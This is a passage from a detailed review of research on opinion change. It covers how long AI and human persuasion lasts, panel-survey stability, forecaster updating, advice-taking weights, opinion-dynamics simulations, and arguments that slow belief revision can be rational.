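The same experiments compared AI with human persuaders. Randomly recruited online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional fundraisers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points. Unrestricted AI systems moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points.

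When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a human's messages, its factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its effect fell to the level of the coached debaters. Tripling the number of claims thus added about 4 points to an effect of nearly 10. This resembles the chip experiments, in which people moved further after more evidence but gave each extra piece less weight. The comparison is loose because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a claim about housing policy.

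### How quickly persuasion fades

Few experimenters measure their participants again later, and those who do usually find that much of the change has disappeared. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* combined 18 experiments and found that effects were about half their original size after ten days. The effects of information lasted longer than those of messages that only emphasised one side of an issue. The table compares these results with follow-ups of conversations, whose effects are in points on a 100-point scale.

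| Message | Immediate effect | Share remaining | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 survey experiments (Coppock) | Varied | About half | 10 days |
| Conversation with GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 10 points | 36–42% | 1 month |
| Conversation with an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 14% | 5–10 months |
| Conversation with a person (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 7.3 points | 5% | 5–10 months |

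The last two rows come from 2,782 people, most of whom answered about ten months after their conversation. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

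Even these small remaining effects help rule out the objection that participants in persuasion experiments give the answer they think the researchers want. Participants who were only trying to please the researchers would have little reason to keep doing so for ten months.

Most of the loss in persuasion seems to happen in the first days or weeks. If persuasion faded at a constant rate, 14% remaining after ten months would mean that about 82% remained after one month, which is twice what the 2025 experiment found. In the one experiment Coppock had followed for 30 days, effects also shrank early, by the tenth day, and then held steady. These experiments used different messages and topics, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how persuasion fades.

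Some effects persist more than is typical, and others less. In the tax experiment, the Republicans recruited online kept 80% of the effect after ten days and the Democrats 58%, while the policy professionals kept less than half. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five articles in all and found average effects of about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale that lasted at least a month. In the study of conspiracy beliefs, the effect was still present after two months.

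The averaging rule can make an effect fade without any stubbornness, though the fading looks like stubbornness because people seem to return to where they started. Suppose two people have the same opinion until one reads an article, and both then hear the same conversations and news reports. Each later message moves both people a fraction α of the way towards it, so it also shrinks the difference between them by that fraction. With an α of 0.1, 20 later messages leave 12% of the article's effect. Under Bayes' rule, later evidence adds the same amount to both people's log odds, so the difference between them doesn't shrink. Forgetting would also remove the difference.

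This may be why the conspiracy effect lasted longer than the political ones. People probably hear few new arguments about a particular conspiracy theory and many about taxes and immigration. It is equally possible that a factual belief is easier to settle than a preference between policies.

A model also needs to specify how repeated messages affect people, but there is little evidence on this. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people read either one or three messages about climate change, spaced two days or a week apart, and researchers followed them for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effects more durable, but only in the short term. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that a single short article or video from partisan media could persuade people for up to a week. They concluded that detecting a build-up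 from repeated doses would require an unrealistic number of participants. An experimental α for one message is therefore much better supported than any rule for combining the effects of a year of messages.

### Settled opinions in panel surveys

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people several times, years apart. It can show whether changes of opinion last, but it cannot measure the effect of any one message, because nobody controls what the participants hear in between.

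Two interviews are not enough to establish whether a person's opinion has changed. Someone who answers 3 in one year and 5 two years later may have changed their mind, or may have a settled view around 4 and have answered slightly differently each time. A third interview helps to separate these cases. If the person changed their mind, the best prediction of their third answer is 5, and the first answer adds nothing. If their view is settled, the first two answers are equally good measures of it, and the best prediction is their average, 4.

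The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey turned this into a test in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They fitted the equation

third answer = a + φ × [β × second answer + (1 − β) × first answer]

where φ measures how well earlier answers predict later ones, a is a constant, and β divides the weight between the two earlier answers. A β of 1 means that people keep whatever opinion they have most recently formed. A β of 0.5 means that they vary around a settled position.

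Kiley and Vaisey tested whether people's answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour showed lasting change or settled positions. The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, whose participants in panels between 2006 and 2014 were interviewed three times, two years apart. The results differed between questions, but overall they fitted settled positions better than lasting change. Most of the change from one interview to the next appeared to be temporary or to come from imprecise answers. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

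Random variation in people's answers around fixed positions cancels out in a large sample, which helps explain why the overall distribution of opinions barely moves. A modeller who attributed every changed answer to social influence would greatly overestimate how persuadable people are.

The test is hard to interpret when answers mix real change with random error. If a person has changed their mind but their second answer also contains some error, the first answer still helps to predict the third, and β falls between 0.5 and 1. The same value could arise because everyone changes a little or because a few people change completely. Small lasting effects, such as the 1.9 points that remained ten months after an AI conversation, would also be hard to detect because one person's survey answers ordinarily vary by much more than that.

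### Slow averages and fast forecasters

Survey questions about policy have no correct answer, so people who change their answers slowly are not necessarily making a mistake. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, and economists have studied decades of records from professional forecasters, who predict quantities such as inflation and revise their predictions every quarter.

Information rigidity is the economists' term for a slow response of forecasts to news. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) how to measure it without knowing what the news was. Suppose that a fraction λ of forecasters miss the news each quarter and keep their old forecast, while the rest switch to the best available forecast. Then

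average forecast = (1 − λ) × best forecast + λ × previous average forecast

Rearranging gives

best forecast − average forecast = λ/(1 − λ) × (average forecast − previous average forecast)

The best forecast differs from the eventual outcome only by an unpredictable error. The left side is therefore the predictable part of the average forecaster's error, and the last bracket is their most recent revision. If λ is above 0, the outcome tends to be higher than the revised forecast after an upward revision.

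Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the multiplier λ/(1 − λ) at about 1.2 for American inflation forecasts. This implies a λ of about 0.54, so a typical forecaster takes in new information every six or seven months. If news should raise the inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, the average forecast first rises to only 2.46%, and the rest of the adjustment follows over later quarters.

The average forecast would behave in exactly the same way, and give the same number, if every forecaster followed the news each quarter but saw only an imprecise version of it, and so sensibly moved just 46% of the way toward what they saw. The problem of telling inertia from partial movement arises here again, with λ as the inertia and 0.46 as the α.

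Individual records help to separate them. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and their co-authors applied the same method to individual forecasts of a range of economic and financial variables. They found that the average forecast usually moved too little, but individual forecasts usually moved too far. When one forecaster raised a prediction, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

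The average forecast can move too little even when individual forecasters move too far, if they receive different news. Suppose an event should raise everyone's forecast by one point. Half the forecasters hear about it and raise theirs by 1.5 points, while the other half hear nothing and don't change theirs. The average rises by only 0.75 points, even though everyone who heard the news overreacted. Bordalo and colleagues explain the forecasting records with a model of this general kind, in which each forecaster sees different information and exaggerates its importance.

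Some of the apparent overreaction could be noise. A forecaster who carelessly enters a number that is too high will produce both an upward revision and an outcome below the forecast. Even so, a slow average forecast does not reliably show that individuals update slowly. The finding also fits the experiments in which the same people underreacted when they inferred a state and overreacted when they forecast an outcome. A model calibrated only on the average forecast might give every agent a small α, when it would be more accurate to model agents who seldom hear the news but revise sharply when they do.

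### Frequent small revisions

Economic forecasters all predict the same few quantities, so it is hard to tell whether a particular way of revising their forecasts makes them more accurate. Forecasting tournaments allow a better comparison. *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov, Jens Witkowski and their co-authors, uses data from a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 questions about world events. Participants gave a probability for each event and could revise it as often as they liked until the question closed.

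The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their original judgement or to make rare, large revisions. Frequent revisers had more general knowledge and more open-minded attitudes, gathered more information, and improved over time. Those who revised in small steps did better on tests of abstract reasoning, and their advantage came from more accurate first forecasts, which needed less correction.

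Most daily news about an event several months away is weak evidence, so small revisions to a forecast are not by themselves a sign of underinference. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and always moves up or down by five points needs 100 revisions on average to reach certainty, and one who starts at 90% needs 36.

The link between small steps and accuracy does not prove that taking smaller steps would make a poor forecaster better, because skilled people may do both. The tournament offers some evidence on this. The organisers trained some participants in probabilistic reasoning, which improved their accuracy, and the researchers attribute part of the improvement to smaller revisions. For a modeller, how often a person revises and how far they move each time are separate quantities. A forecaster who changes a probability by two points every few days may cover the same distance as one who changes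 it by 20 points twice a year, but the tournament suggests that the first will usually be more accurate.

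## Experiments on taking other people's opinions into account

In most persuasion experiments, researchers cannot say exactly where a message falls on the opinion scale, so any α calculated from them is partly guesswork. Psychologists who study advice avoid this problem by using numbers for both the opinions and the advice. A participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity such as the calories in an orange, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The other person is called the adviser, but is usually an earlier participant who did not intend to give advice.

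Those three numbers are enough to solve the averaging rule for α:

α = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 100 points toward the advice, so α is 0.3. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative α, and someone who overshoots it has an α above 1. Both are rare, and researchers often discard such answers or count them as 0 or 1.

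### People favour their own estimates

When two people are equally reliable, neither has a reason to prefer their own estimate, so each should move about halfway toward the other's (α = 0.5). Most people move less, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They also found that people quickly form a view of how reliable an adviser is, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

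Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. A student who thought the Suez Canal had opened in 1905, for example, might learn that another student had said 1830. It opened in 1869, about halfway between the two. The average α was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average below 0.5. They gave their own first answers more weight than the advice, even though their answers were wrong by 56 years on average and the advisers' by 50. But the students had some sense of how much they knew, since the more accurate half had an average α of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.

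Pooled results from 129 samples, with about 17,300 participants, give a higher average weight of 0.39. The weight rises to 0.48 when researchers describe the adviser as an expert or otherwise likely to be right. The pooled figure may be slightly too high, because studies with low values of α seem to have been less likely to be published.

### What an average of 0.3 can hide

An average α of 0.3 could come from 40% of people ignoring an opinion and the other 60% moving halfway towards it. Yaniv's students behaved somewhat like this. α was about 0.3 or less in 58% of their answers, about 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in the remaining 20%.

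Whether this matters to a modeller depends on whether the same people ignore the opinion each time. If a group starts at 0 and hears an opinion of 100 five times, its average reaches about 83 when everyone moves 30% of the way toward that opinion each time (α = 0.3). The average also reaches about 83 when each person has a fresh 40% chance of ignoring the opinion each time and otherwise moves halfway toward it. But if the same 40% of people always ignore it and the rest move halfway each time, the average reaches only 58 and can never pass 60.

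In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues counted how often people declined advice (α = 0), adopted it (α = 1) or compromised, using more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But individuals and studies differed a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

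### Swapping people's answers with the advice

Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. People who know more can think of more reasons, which would also explain why the better-informed students gave advice less weight.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this explanation by deceiving people about which estimate was theirs. Americans recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers beside one attributed to another participant, and could revise. On one question, the researchers labelled the participant's real answer as the other person's and a made-up number as the participant's own.

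If people favour their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them, participants should have sided with the "advice" on that question, which was really their own estimate, giving an α above 0.5. Among participants who did not report noticing the switch, α was 0.39. They gave more weight to a number they had never chosen than to their own estimate, because the researchers had told them that number was theirs.

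On ordinary questions α was only 0.23, so the real answer still had some influence. Trouche and colleagues suspected that repetition was the cause, because people tend to believe things they have encountered before. In later experiments, they used the same participant's answer to a different question as the false "own" answer, which made both numbers equally familiar.

| Experiment | α, ordinary questions | α, swapped questions |
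|---|---|---|
| 1. False answer made up | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. False answer taken from another question | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As 2, with both numbers lowered by one year | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. As 3, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

When the researchers described the switch afterwards, 16% to 32% of participants said they had noticed it, and the table leaves them out. Most of them could not say which question it involved, so some had probably not noticed it.

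Remembered reasons therefore cannot be the whole explanation. People might still invent reasons for any number presented as their own. The fourth experiment used an instruction meant to leave them less time to do this, and α did not rise. But the instruction only shortened the average response from 6.3 seconds to 5.4, so this was not a strong test. Yaniv had found that more accurate participants discounted advice more, but Trouche and colleagues did not. They took this as evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they think they are better than others, although they never asked participants how good they thought they were.

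Their own proposal, vigilant conservatism, is that people are cautious by default about what others tell them, because other people's interests may differ from theirs, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this caution. The experiments fit this account, but they are mainly evidence against rival explanations. The adviser was always an anonymous stranger with nothing to gain, so the experiments did not test whether people respond to the adviser's interests.

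Other evidence also suggests that people give less weight to others' estimates when they have an estimate of their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining the estimates of two other people. Trouche and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel, in which people who had not yet formed an opinion weighed other people's estimates with little bias. An α measured on people who have just committed to an answer therefore poorly predicts how undecided people will respond.

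### An influence map

Psychologists ran these experiments to understand individuals, but Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, used the same design to write the rules for a simulation. First, 52 people answered 32 general knowledge questions, such as the length of the river Oder, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. Another 59 people then answered 15 of these questions. After each one, they saw the answer and confidence of a randomly chosen member of the first group and could revise their own.

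In the 885 encounters, people kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other person's answer 4% of the time. When they compromised, they moved on average 40% of the way to the other person's answer. The average α over all encounters was therefore about 0.43 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.21.

The researchers then drew an "influence map". One axis is the gap between the two answers divided by the participant's own answer, so someone who says 200 and hears 300 has a value of 0.5. The other axis is the difference in confidence. Each region shows what most people did there, and the researchers simplified these regions into rules for their simulated agents.

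| Gap between answers | Other person no more confident | Other 1 or 2 points more confident | Other at least 3 points more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 0.3 to 1.1 | Keep | Compromise | Adopt |
| Over 1.1 | Keep | Keep | Compromise |

An agent who meets somebody with a similar answer and at least as much confidence often becomes more confident without changing their own answer.

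Moussaïd and colleagues gave 52 simulated agents the real answers and confidence levels of the first group, then paired them at random for 300 rounds. Most agents ended up with similar answers, but these were usually not the average of the initial answers, and not reliably nearer the truth. Once enough agents held similar answers, they raised one another's confidence, which drew in more agents. Either a large cluster of unsure agents or a few very confident ones could start this process.

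The researchers simulated groups in which a minority of "experts" shared one opinion with a confidence of 6, while the majority shared another with a confidence of 1 to 3. When fewer than about 10% of agents were experts, the group moved to the majority's view. Between 10% and 20%, the outcome shifted to the experts' view, so the researchers estimated the tipping point at 15%. Adding agents with random opinions and low confidence made little difference until they exceeded about 70% of the population.

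The word "expert" overstates these agents' knowledge, because the simulation gives them only confidence. Among the 52 real people, confidence hardly correlated with accuracy, although 80% of answers given with a confidence of 6 were within 30% of the truth.

The tipping point also depends heavily on what people do when someone far more confident disagrees with them, which is where the data are sparsest. Only about 35 of the 885 encounters ended in adoption. The rules give every agent in a region the most common response there, so if 55% of people in a region kept their answer, every agent there keeps it. Nobody has checked the 15% figure against real groups in this experiment, where each person saw one other answer per question. Moussaïd and colleagues say the simulated outcomes need testing.

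### When confidence matters and distance does not

Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, ran a variant with 85 science and engineering students in Argentina. The students answered 20 questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They then went through the questions again with a reference answer beside each. For half the questions, the researchers said the reference came from one earlier participant and gave that person's confidence. For the rest, they said it was a group's average. They had actually generated every reference at random within 20% of the correct answer, and the confidence levels were also random.

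When the reference supposedly came from one person, students kept their answer in about 61% of cases, compromised in 25% and adopted the reference in 14%. With a supposed group average, the figures were 53%, 38% and 9%. Compromisers moved about 60% of the way to the reference, so the average α was 0.29 for one person and 0.32 for a group. These averages look typical of the advice experiments, although more than half of the answers had an α of 0.

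The students' response depended strongly on the difference in confidence. Chacoma and Zanette fitted curves to the frequencies, which give the following probabilities.

| Student's confidence compared with the reference | Keep | Compromise | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points higher | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 points higher | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Equal | 68% | 25% | 8% |
| 3 points lower | 36% | 32% | 32% |
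| 5 points lower | 10% | 28% | 62% |

Other studies provide good evidence that confident people have more influence. *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (2020) reports experiments in which members of small teams rated how much influence they gave one another. They gave more to colleagues with greater expertise and confidence.

The gap between the two answers, by contrast, hardly affected whether the Argentine students kept, compromised or adopted. The three responses also overlapped so much that Chacoma and Zanette thought an influence map was not justified. In their simulation, agents choose among the three responses at random, with the probabilities in the table, and a compromise can fall anywhere between the two opinions. The agents always reach full agreement, close to the average of their initial opinions, unless the modeller adds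 leaders who never change their minds. One leader eventually brings everyone to the leader's view. Two leaders who disagree prevent consensus, and can split the population into two camps if agents meet them often enough.

The simulation also shows how badly an average α can mislead. Suppose opinions in a large population have a variance of V, and an agent moves a fraction α towards the opinion of someone chosen at random. The variance of its new opinion is, on average,

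[(1 − α)² + α²] × V

If everyone has an α of 0.2, each encounter reduces the variance of opinions from V to 0.68V, and their spread (the standard deviation) halves after about four encounters per agent. In Chacoma and Zanette's simulation, most agents soon reach full confidence, so they usually meet as equals and the "Equal" row applies. The average α in that row is also 0.2, but the spread takes about 16 encounters per agent to halve.

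This is because the bracket equals 1 both when α is 0 and when α is 1. Someone who copies another person's opinion exactly removes one view and duplicates another, which on average leaves the spread of opinions unchanged. Only compromises reduce the spread on average, and only a quarter of these encounters end in one.

### Predicting revisions that the model has not seen

Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) set out to predict how people would answer, which neither simulation had to do. For *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, they recruited 861 people online. Participants in groups of six either estimated what percentage of a picture was a certain colour or guessed how many small objects it contained. They answered alone, saw the other five answers and answered again, then saw everyone's new answers and answered a third time. Each group did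 this for 30 pictures, and participants earned bonuses for accuracy.

The model is the averaging rule, but it uses the group's average instead of the opinion heard and a separate α for each revision. Most people had an α below 0.5. α did not correlate with personality, education or gender.

The researchers calibrated the model on some of the data and tested it on the rest. Their baseline was the no-change model, in which everyone keeps their first answer. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in predicting people's final answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

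| | Colour game | Counting game |
|---|---|---|
| No-change model | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Averaging rule, same two values of α for everyone | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Error that no model could remove | 5.4 | 8.2 |

The averaging rule reduced the error by 31% in the colour game and by 18% in the counting game. Estimating a separate α for each person worked worse than assuming no change unless the researchers had more than about five earlier pictures from that person, because with less data the estimates mostly reflected noise. When only a few earlier answers were available, sorting people into two types worked better, but it improved the predictions only slightly. A modeller who estimates a personal α for each agent from two or three survey answers would probably do worse than one who gives every agent the same value.

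The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 207 of the participants. They saw some pictures twice without being told, and a computer played the other five members of the group. The second time, the computer shifted those five answers so that they were exactly as far from the participant's new first answer as before. People revised their answers by different amounts the two times, whereas a perfectly consistent person would have revised by the same amount.

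Vande Kerckhove and colleagues conclude that such inconsistency explains more than two-thirds of the model's remaining error. They get this share by dividing the typical error due to inconsistency by the model's typical error. But independent errors add as squares, so inconsistency accounts for about 43% of the remaining squared error in the colour game and 72% in the counting game. This leaves more room to improve the model of the colour game than a two-thirds share would, although they note that their estimate of the inconsistency is probably too low.

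### Why the studies disagree about distance

Modellers who use a confidence bound ε assume that people ignore opinions far from their own. Moussaïd and colleagues found that opinions at a moderate distance had the most influence, while Chacoma and Zanette found that distance had no effect.

The results probably differ partly because the other answers came from different sources. Chacoma and Zanette's references were always close to the truth, so a student who saw a large gap between their own answer and the reference was usually badly wrong, and may have suspected it. In the experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, the other answer came from a real person and could be far from the truth, so a large gap was often a good reason to doubt that person.

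The two teams also measured the distance between answers differently. One divided the gap by the person's own answer, so someone who says 100 and hears 300 is at a distance of 2, while someone who says 300 and hears 100 is at a distance of only 0.67. On this measure, an answer lower than one's own can never be more than 1 away, so the "over 1.1" row of the influence map contains only people who heard a number more than twice their own. Chacoma and Zanette used logarithms, which give both people in this example the same distance.

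Yaniv chose advice that was near to, moderately far from or very far from each person's first answer. Among the more knowledgeable half of participants, α fell from 0.33 to 0.27 to 0.17 as the distance grew. Among the less knowledgeable half, it went from 0.44 to 0.53 to 0.49, with no clear trend. This fits the explanation about suspected ignorance, since people with little idea of the answer have little reason to reject surprising advice. But when he repeated the experiment with artificial advice a set number of years from the first answer, α fell slightly with distance in both groups.

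The relation between the weight people give advice and its distance from their own estimate may also be curved. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it than to advice in between. Someone who has guessed 500 may not bother to change it on hearing 510, because there is little to gain. Studies that cover only part of the range of distances could therefore find that the weight rises with distance, falls or stays the same.

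An α that declines gradually with distance would describe the people in these experiments better than a confidence bound, because their responses don't appear to have a sharp cut-off. A lower α can still produce a larger movement, because it applies to a larger distance. The near, middle and far advice in Yaniv's experiment was on average 24, 50 and 94 years from people's first answers, so the knowledgeable participants moved roughly 8, 14 and 16 years. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also reports that more distant advice had less weight but moved people further. An agent with a confidence bound would not have moved at all for the farthest advice.

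### The limits of estimating dates and calories

Vande Kerckhove and colleagues left out politics and religion because they wanted to reward accuracy, which requires questions with right answers. Moussaïd and colleagues chose neutral questions to keep emotion out, and called studying strong convictions an important next step. Others have since run experiments on contested political opinions.

It is unclear which way the results would change. People who care about an issue may resist more. But when participants know nothing specific about the adviser, the pooled average of α is 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for uncertain or subjective ones, such as share price forecasts and ratings of services, though few people have taken sides on those questions either. Also, when people don't know a date, another person's answer is useful evidence, whereas learning that a stranger wants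 lower taxes gives them little reason to want lower taxes too.

The measure does not capture changes in confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that advice which largely agrees with a person's estimate hardly moves it, but can still change how sure they are. An α near 0 could therefore come from someone who ignored the advice or from someone who was reassured by it, and the second person may be harder to persuade next time.

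Most experiments also use a single adviser, and most participants have been from Western countries, as *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) notes. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. A model that applies an α of 0.3 to each of eight neighbours in turn would move its agents 94% of the way to a view that all eight share, much further than people moved in any of these experiments.

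The simulations also apply rules measured at the first encounter to hundreds of encounters. The experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues included a second revision, and α had already fallen by then. In the colour game, the typical distance between a person's answer and the group average shrank by 24% after the first exchange and by 16% after the next. If α keeps falling, groups may never agree. However, a steady pull back towards the initial opinion would produce the same pattern. The stubborn person described earlier, who starts at 20 and keeps hearing 80, would show an α of 0.24 after the first message and 0.18 after the second. Three rounds of answers are too few to tell whether people become less open to influence over time or were stubborn from the start.

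## Whether slow revision is a mistake

Weak evidence should change people's beliefs only a little, and the most accurate forecasters in the tournament revised in small steps. Cases in which people revised less than the experimenter's likelihood ratio required are harder to judge. Calling this a mistake assumes that participants gave the evidence the same likelihood ratio. Psychologists and philosophers have suggested reasons why they might not have, or why they might be entitled to keep a belief even if they did.

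### Doubt about the source

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010) argue in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* that participants do not take everything an experimenter tells them at face value. In their model, a participant sees only a report of the evidence. In a chip experiment, the evidence is a random draw and the report is the chip the experimenter holds up.

Suppose a participant thinks that half the chips are genuine draws from one of the 70–30 bags and that the other half are as likely to be red as blue. A red chip then appears with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the bag is mostly red and 0.4 if it is mostly blue, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5 instead of 7/3. A surplus of four reds gives odds of 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, that the bag is mostly red, which is a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.97. The experimenter would record an evidence weight c of 0.48,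 although the participant followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Such doubts would often have been correct. In many of the classic experiments the draws were not random, because the experimenter could recognise the chips by touch and choose the colour. There is also some evidence that participants are wary. Corner and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Larry Christensen, in which people who had already been through one experimental manipulation, deceptive or not, responded less to an attempt to influence what they said. In 2004, Craig McKenzie and colleagues found that some apparently irrational confidence judgements made sense once their model assumed that participants did not fully believe the experimenter. But these studies used other tasks, and none measured both a person's trust and their c. Corner and colleagues suggest letting participants draw the chips themselves, which reduced base-rate neglect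 in an earlier experiment.

The amount of doubt required is a problem for this explanation. To justify answering 70% after a surplus of four reds, a participant would have to think that only about a quarter of the chips were genuine. The paper's simulated participant in effect believes that only one in five is. That is a lot of suspicion for what Corner and colleagues describe as a mundane, default response to being in an experiment. People paid for accuracy answer about 67% after a single draw, which implies that they think 85% of chips are genuine. It is unclear why a larger sample should make them so much more suspicious.

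The model also makes c the same however many chips people see. Phillips and Edwards had reported roughly that, but the nine papers that varied only the number of draws found that underinference gets worse with more draws. The simulation gives a lower c for 70–30 bags than for 60–40 bags, as Phillips and Edwards found, but c falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, while Benjamin's pooled estimates imply a fall of about a third.

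Doubt of this kind can only reduce the weight people give to evidence, so it cannot explain why they overreact to very weak signals. It also doesn't explain why people underinfer less when they judge chips one at a time than when they see the whole sample, since a suspicious participant should discount the same chips equally either way. Edwards reported this difference in the 1960s, and Sommer and Hemmer note in *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating* that nobody has identified the mechanism.

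Doubt about the source is a more convincing reason for slow revision outside the chip experiments. People give advice more weight when they have reason to think the adviser is an expert, and someone who distrusts a correction has good reason to keep partly believing the original story.

### Blaming a side assumption

A prediction usually depends on other assumptions besides the belief it is meant to test, so if it fails, a person can blame one of those instead. Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, applies this to rituals that do not work. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations the Azande of Central Africa gave for the errors of their poison oracle, including gathering the wrong poison, breaking a taboo, witchcraft and angry ghosts.

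Suppose a believer is 95% sure that the oracle works and 60% sure that today's consultation met all the conditions. If both are true, the answer is always right; otherwise it is right half the time. A wrong answer rules out the possibility that both were true, which had a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The remaining 0.43 includes 0.38 for a working oracle consulted badly, so the belief in the oracle falls from 95% to 0.38/0.43, or 88%. The side assumption that the conditions were met falls much further, from 60% to 7%.

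If a is the probability that the conditions were met, the likelihood ratios are

wrong answer: 1 − a

right answer: 1 + a

With eight independent conditions, each met 80% of the time, the probability a that all of them are met is only 0.17. A wrong answer then lowers the belief from 95% to 94%. An observer who ignored these conditions would think a single wrong answer disproved the oracle and would regard the believer as extremely stubborn.

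Under Bayes' rule, someone who explains away failures must discount successes to match. With an a of 0.17, a right answer raises the belief only from 95% to 95.7%. But the early anthropologist Edward Tylor, whom Hong quotes, described practitioners for whom one success outweighed many failures, which the rule does not justify.

The protection also weakens as answers accumulate. If the oracle is no better than chance, each pair of one right and one wrong answer multiplies the odds by (1 + a)(1 − a). Seven right and seven wrong answers bring the believer's confidence below 50% when a is 0.6, but it takes more than a hundred of each when a is 0.17. Hong accepts that every failure should reduce confidence slightly, so something else must explain why whole societies keep their rituals. Hong's explanation is that people forget failures or do not report them, have no written records of them, and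 mistake other people's outward conformity for confidence.

Side assumptions, such as the idea that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed his weapons, may help explain some responses to political corrections. They explain little about the chip experiments, where the only assumption a participant can easily doubt is that the experimenter is honest.

### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

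People who make different side assumptions can reasonably revise their beliefs in opposite directions in response to the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite.

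They then worked out when this can happen between two people who agree about how the evidence arises and differ only in their starting probabilities. Both people must move in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the claim in question, but they can move apart if it also depends on something else they disagree about.

Their main example is the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study on each side. Suppose that when most experts are right about deterrence, 90% of studies reach the correct result, and that when most experts are wrong, studies are equally likely to reach either result because the researchers are biased. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts think it does. Bob puts these chances at 20% and 80%.

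The probability that one particular study supports deterrence and another opposes it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Mixed results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which Alice takes as support for deterrence and Bob as evidence against it. Applying Bayes' rule to all the possibilities moves Alice's belief in deterrence from 80% to 88% and Bob's from 20% to 12%.

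Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the experiment, anticipated part of this defence. They accepted that people may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts what they know, but objected that participants then used the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified discounting it. Alice does this in the example, and Bayes' rule permits it as long as she does not discard the unwelcome study altogether. Discarding it would leave her at 93% instead of 88%.

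Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants made these assumptions. The polarization may also need little explanation, since direct measurements of opinion have seldom shown the same effect. *Rational Irrationality* addresses the problem of unknown assumptions by fitting models of this kind to data from an experiment on beliefs about climate change.

In their own experiment, Jern and colleagues controlled the assumptions. They told 417 people that a patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class was more likely, saw two conflicting test results, and judged again. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to a rare disease in the opposite class. The result pointing to the rare disease was probably a false alarm, so participants should have become more certain.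 In another condition they should have become less certain, and in a control condition their certainty should not have changed.

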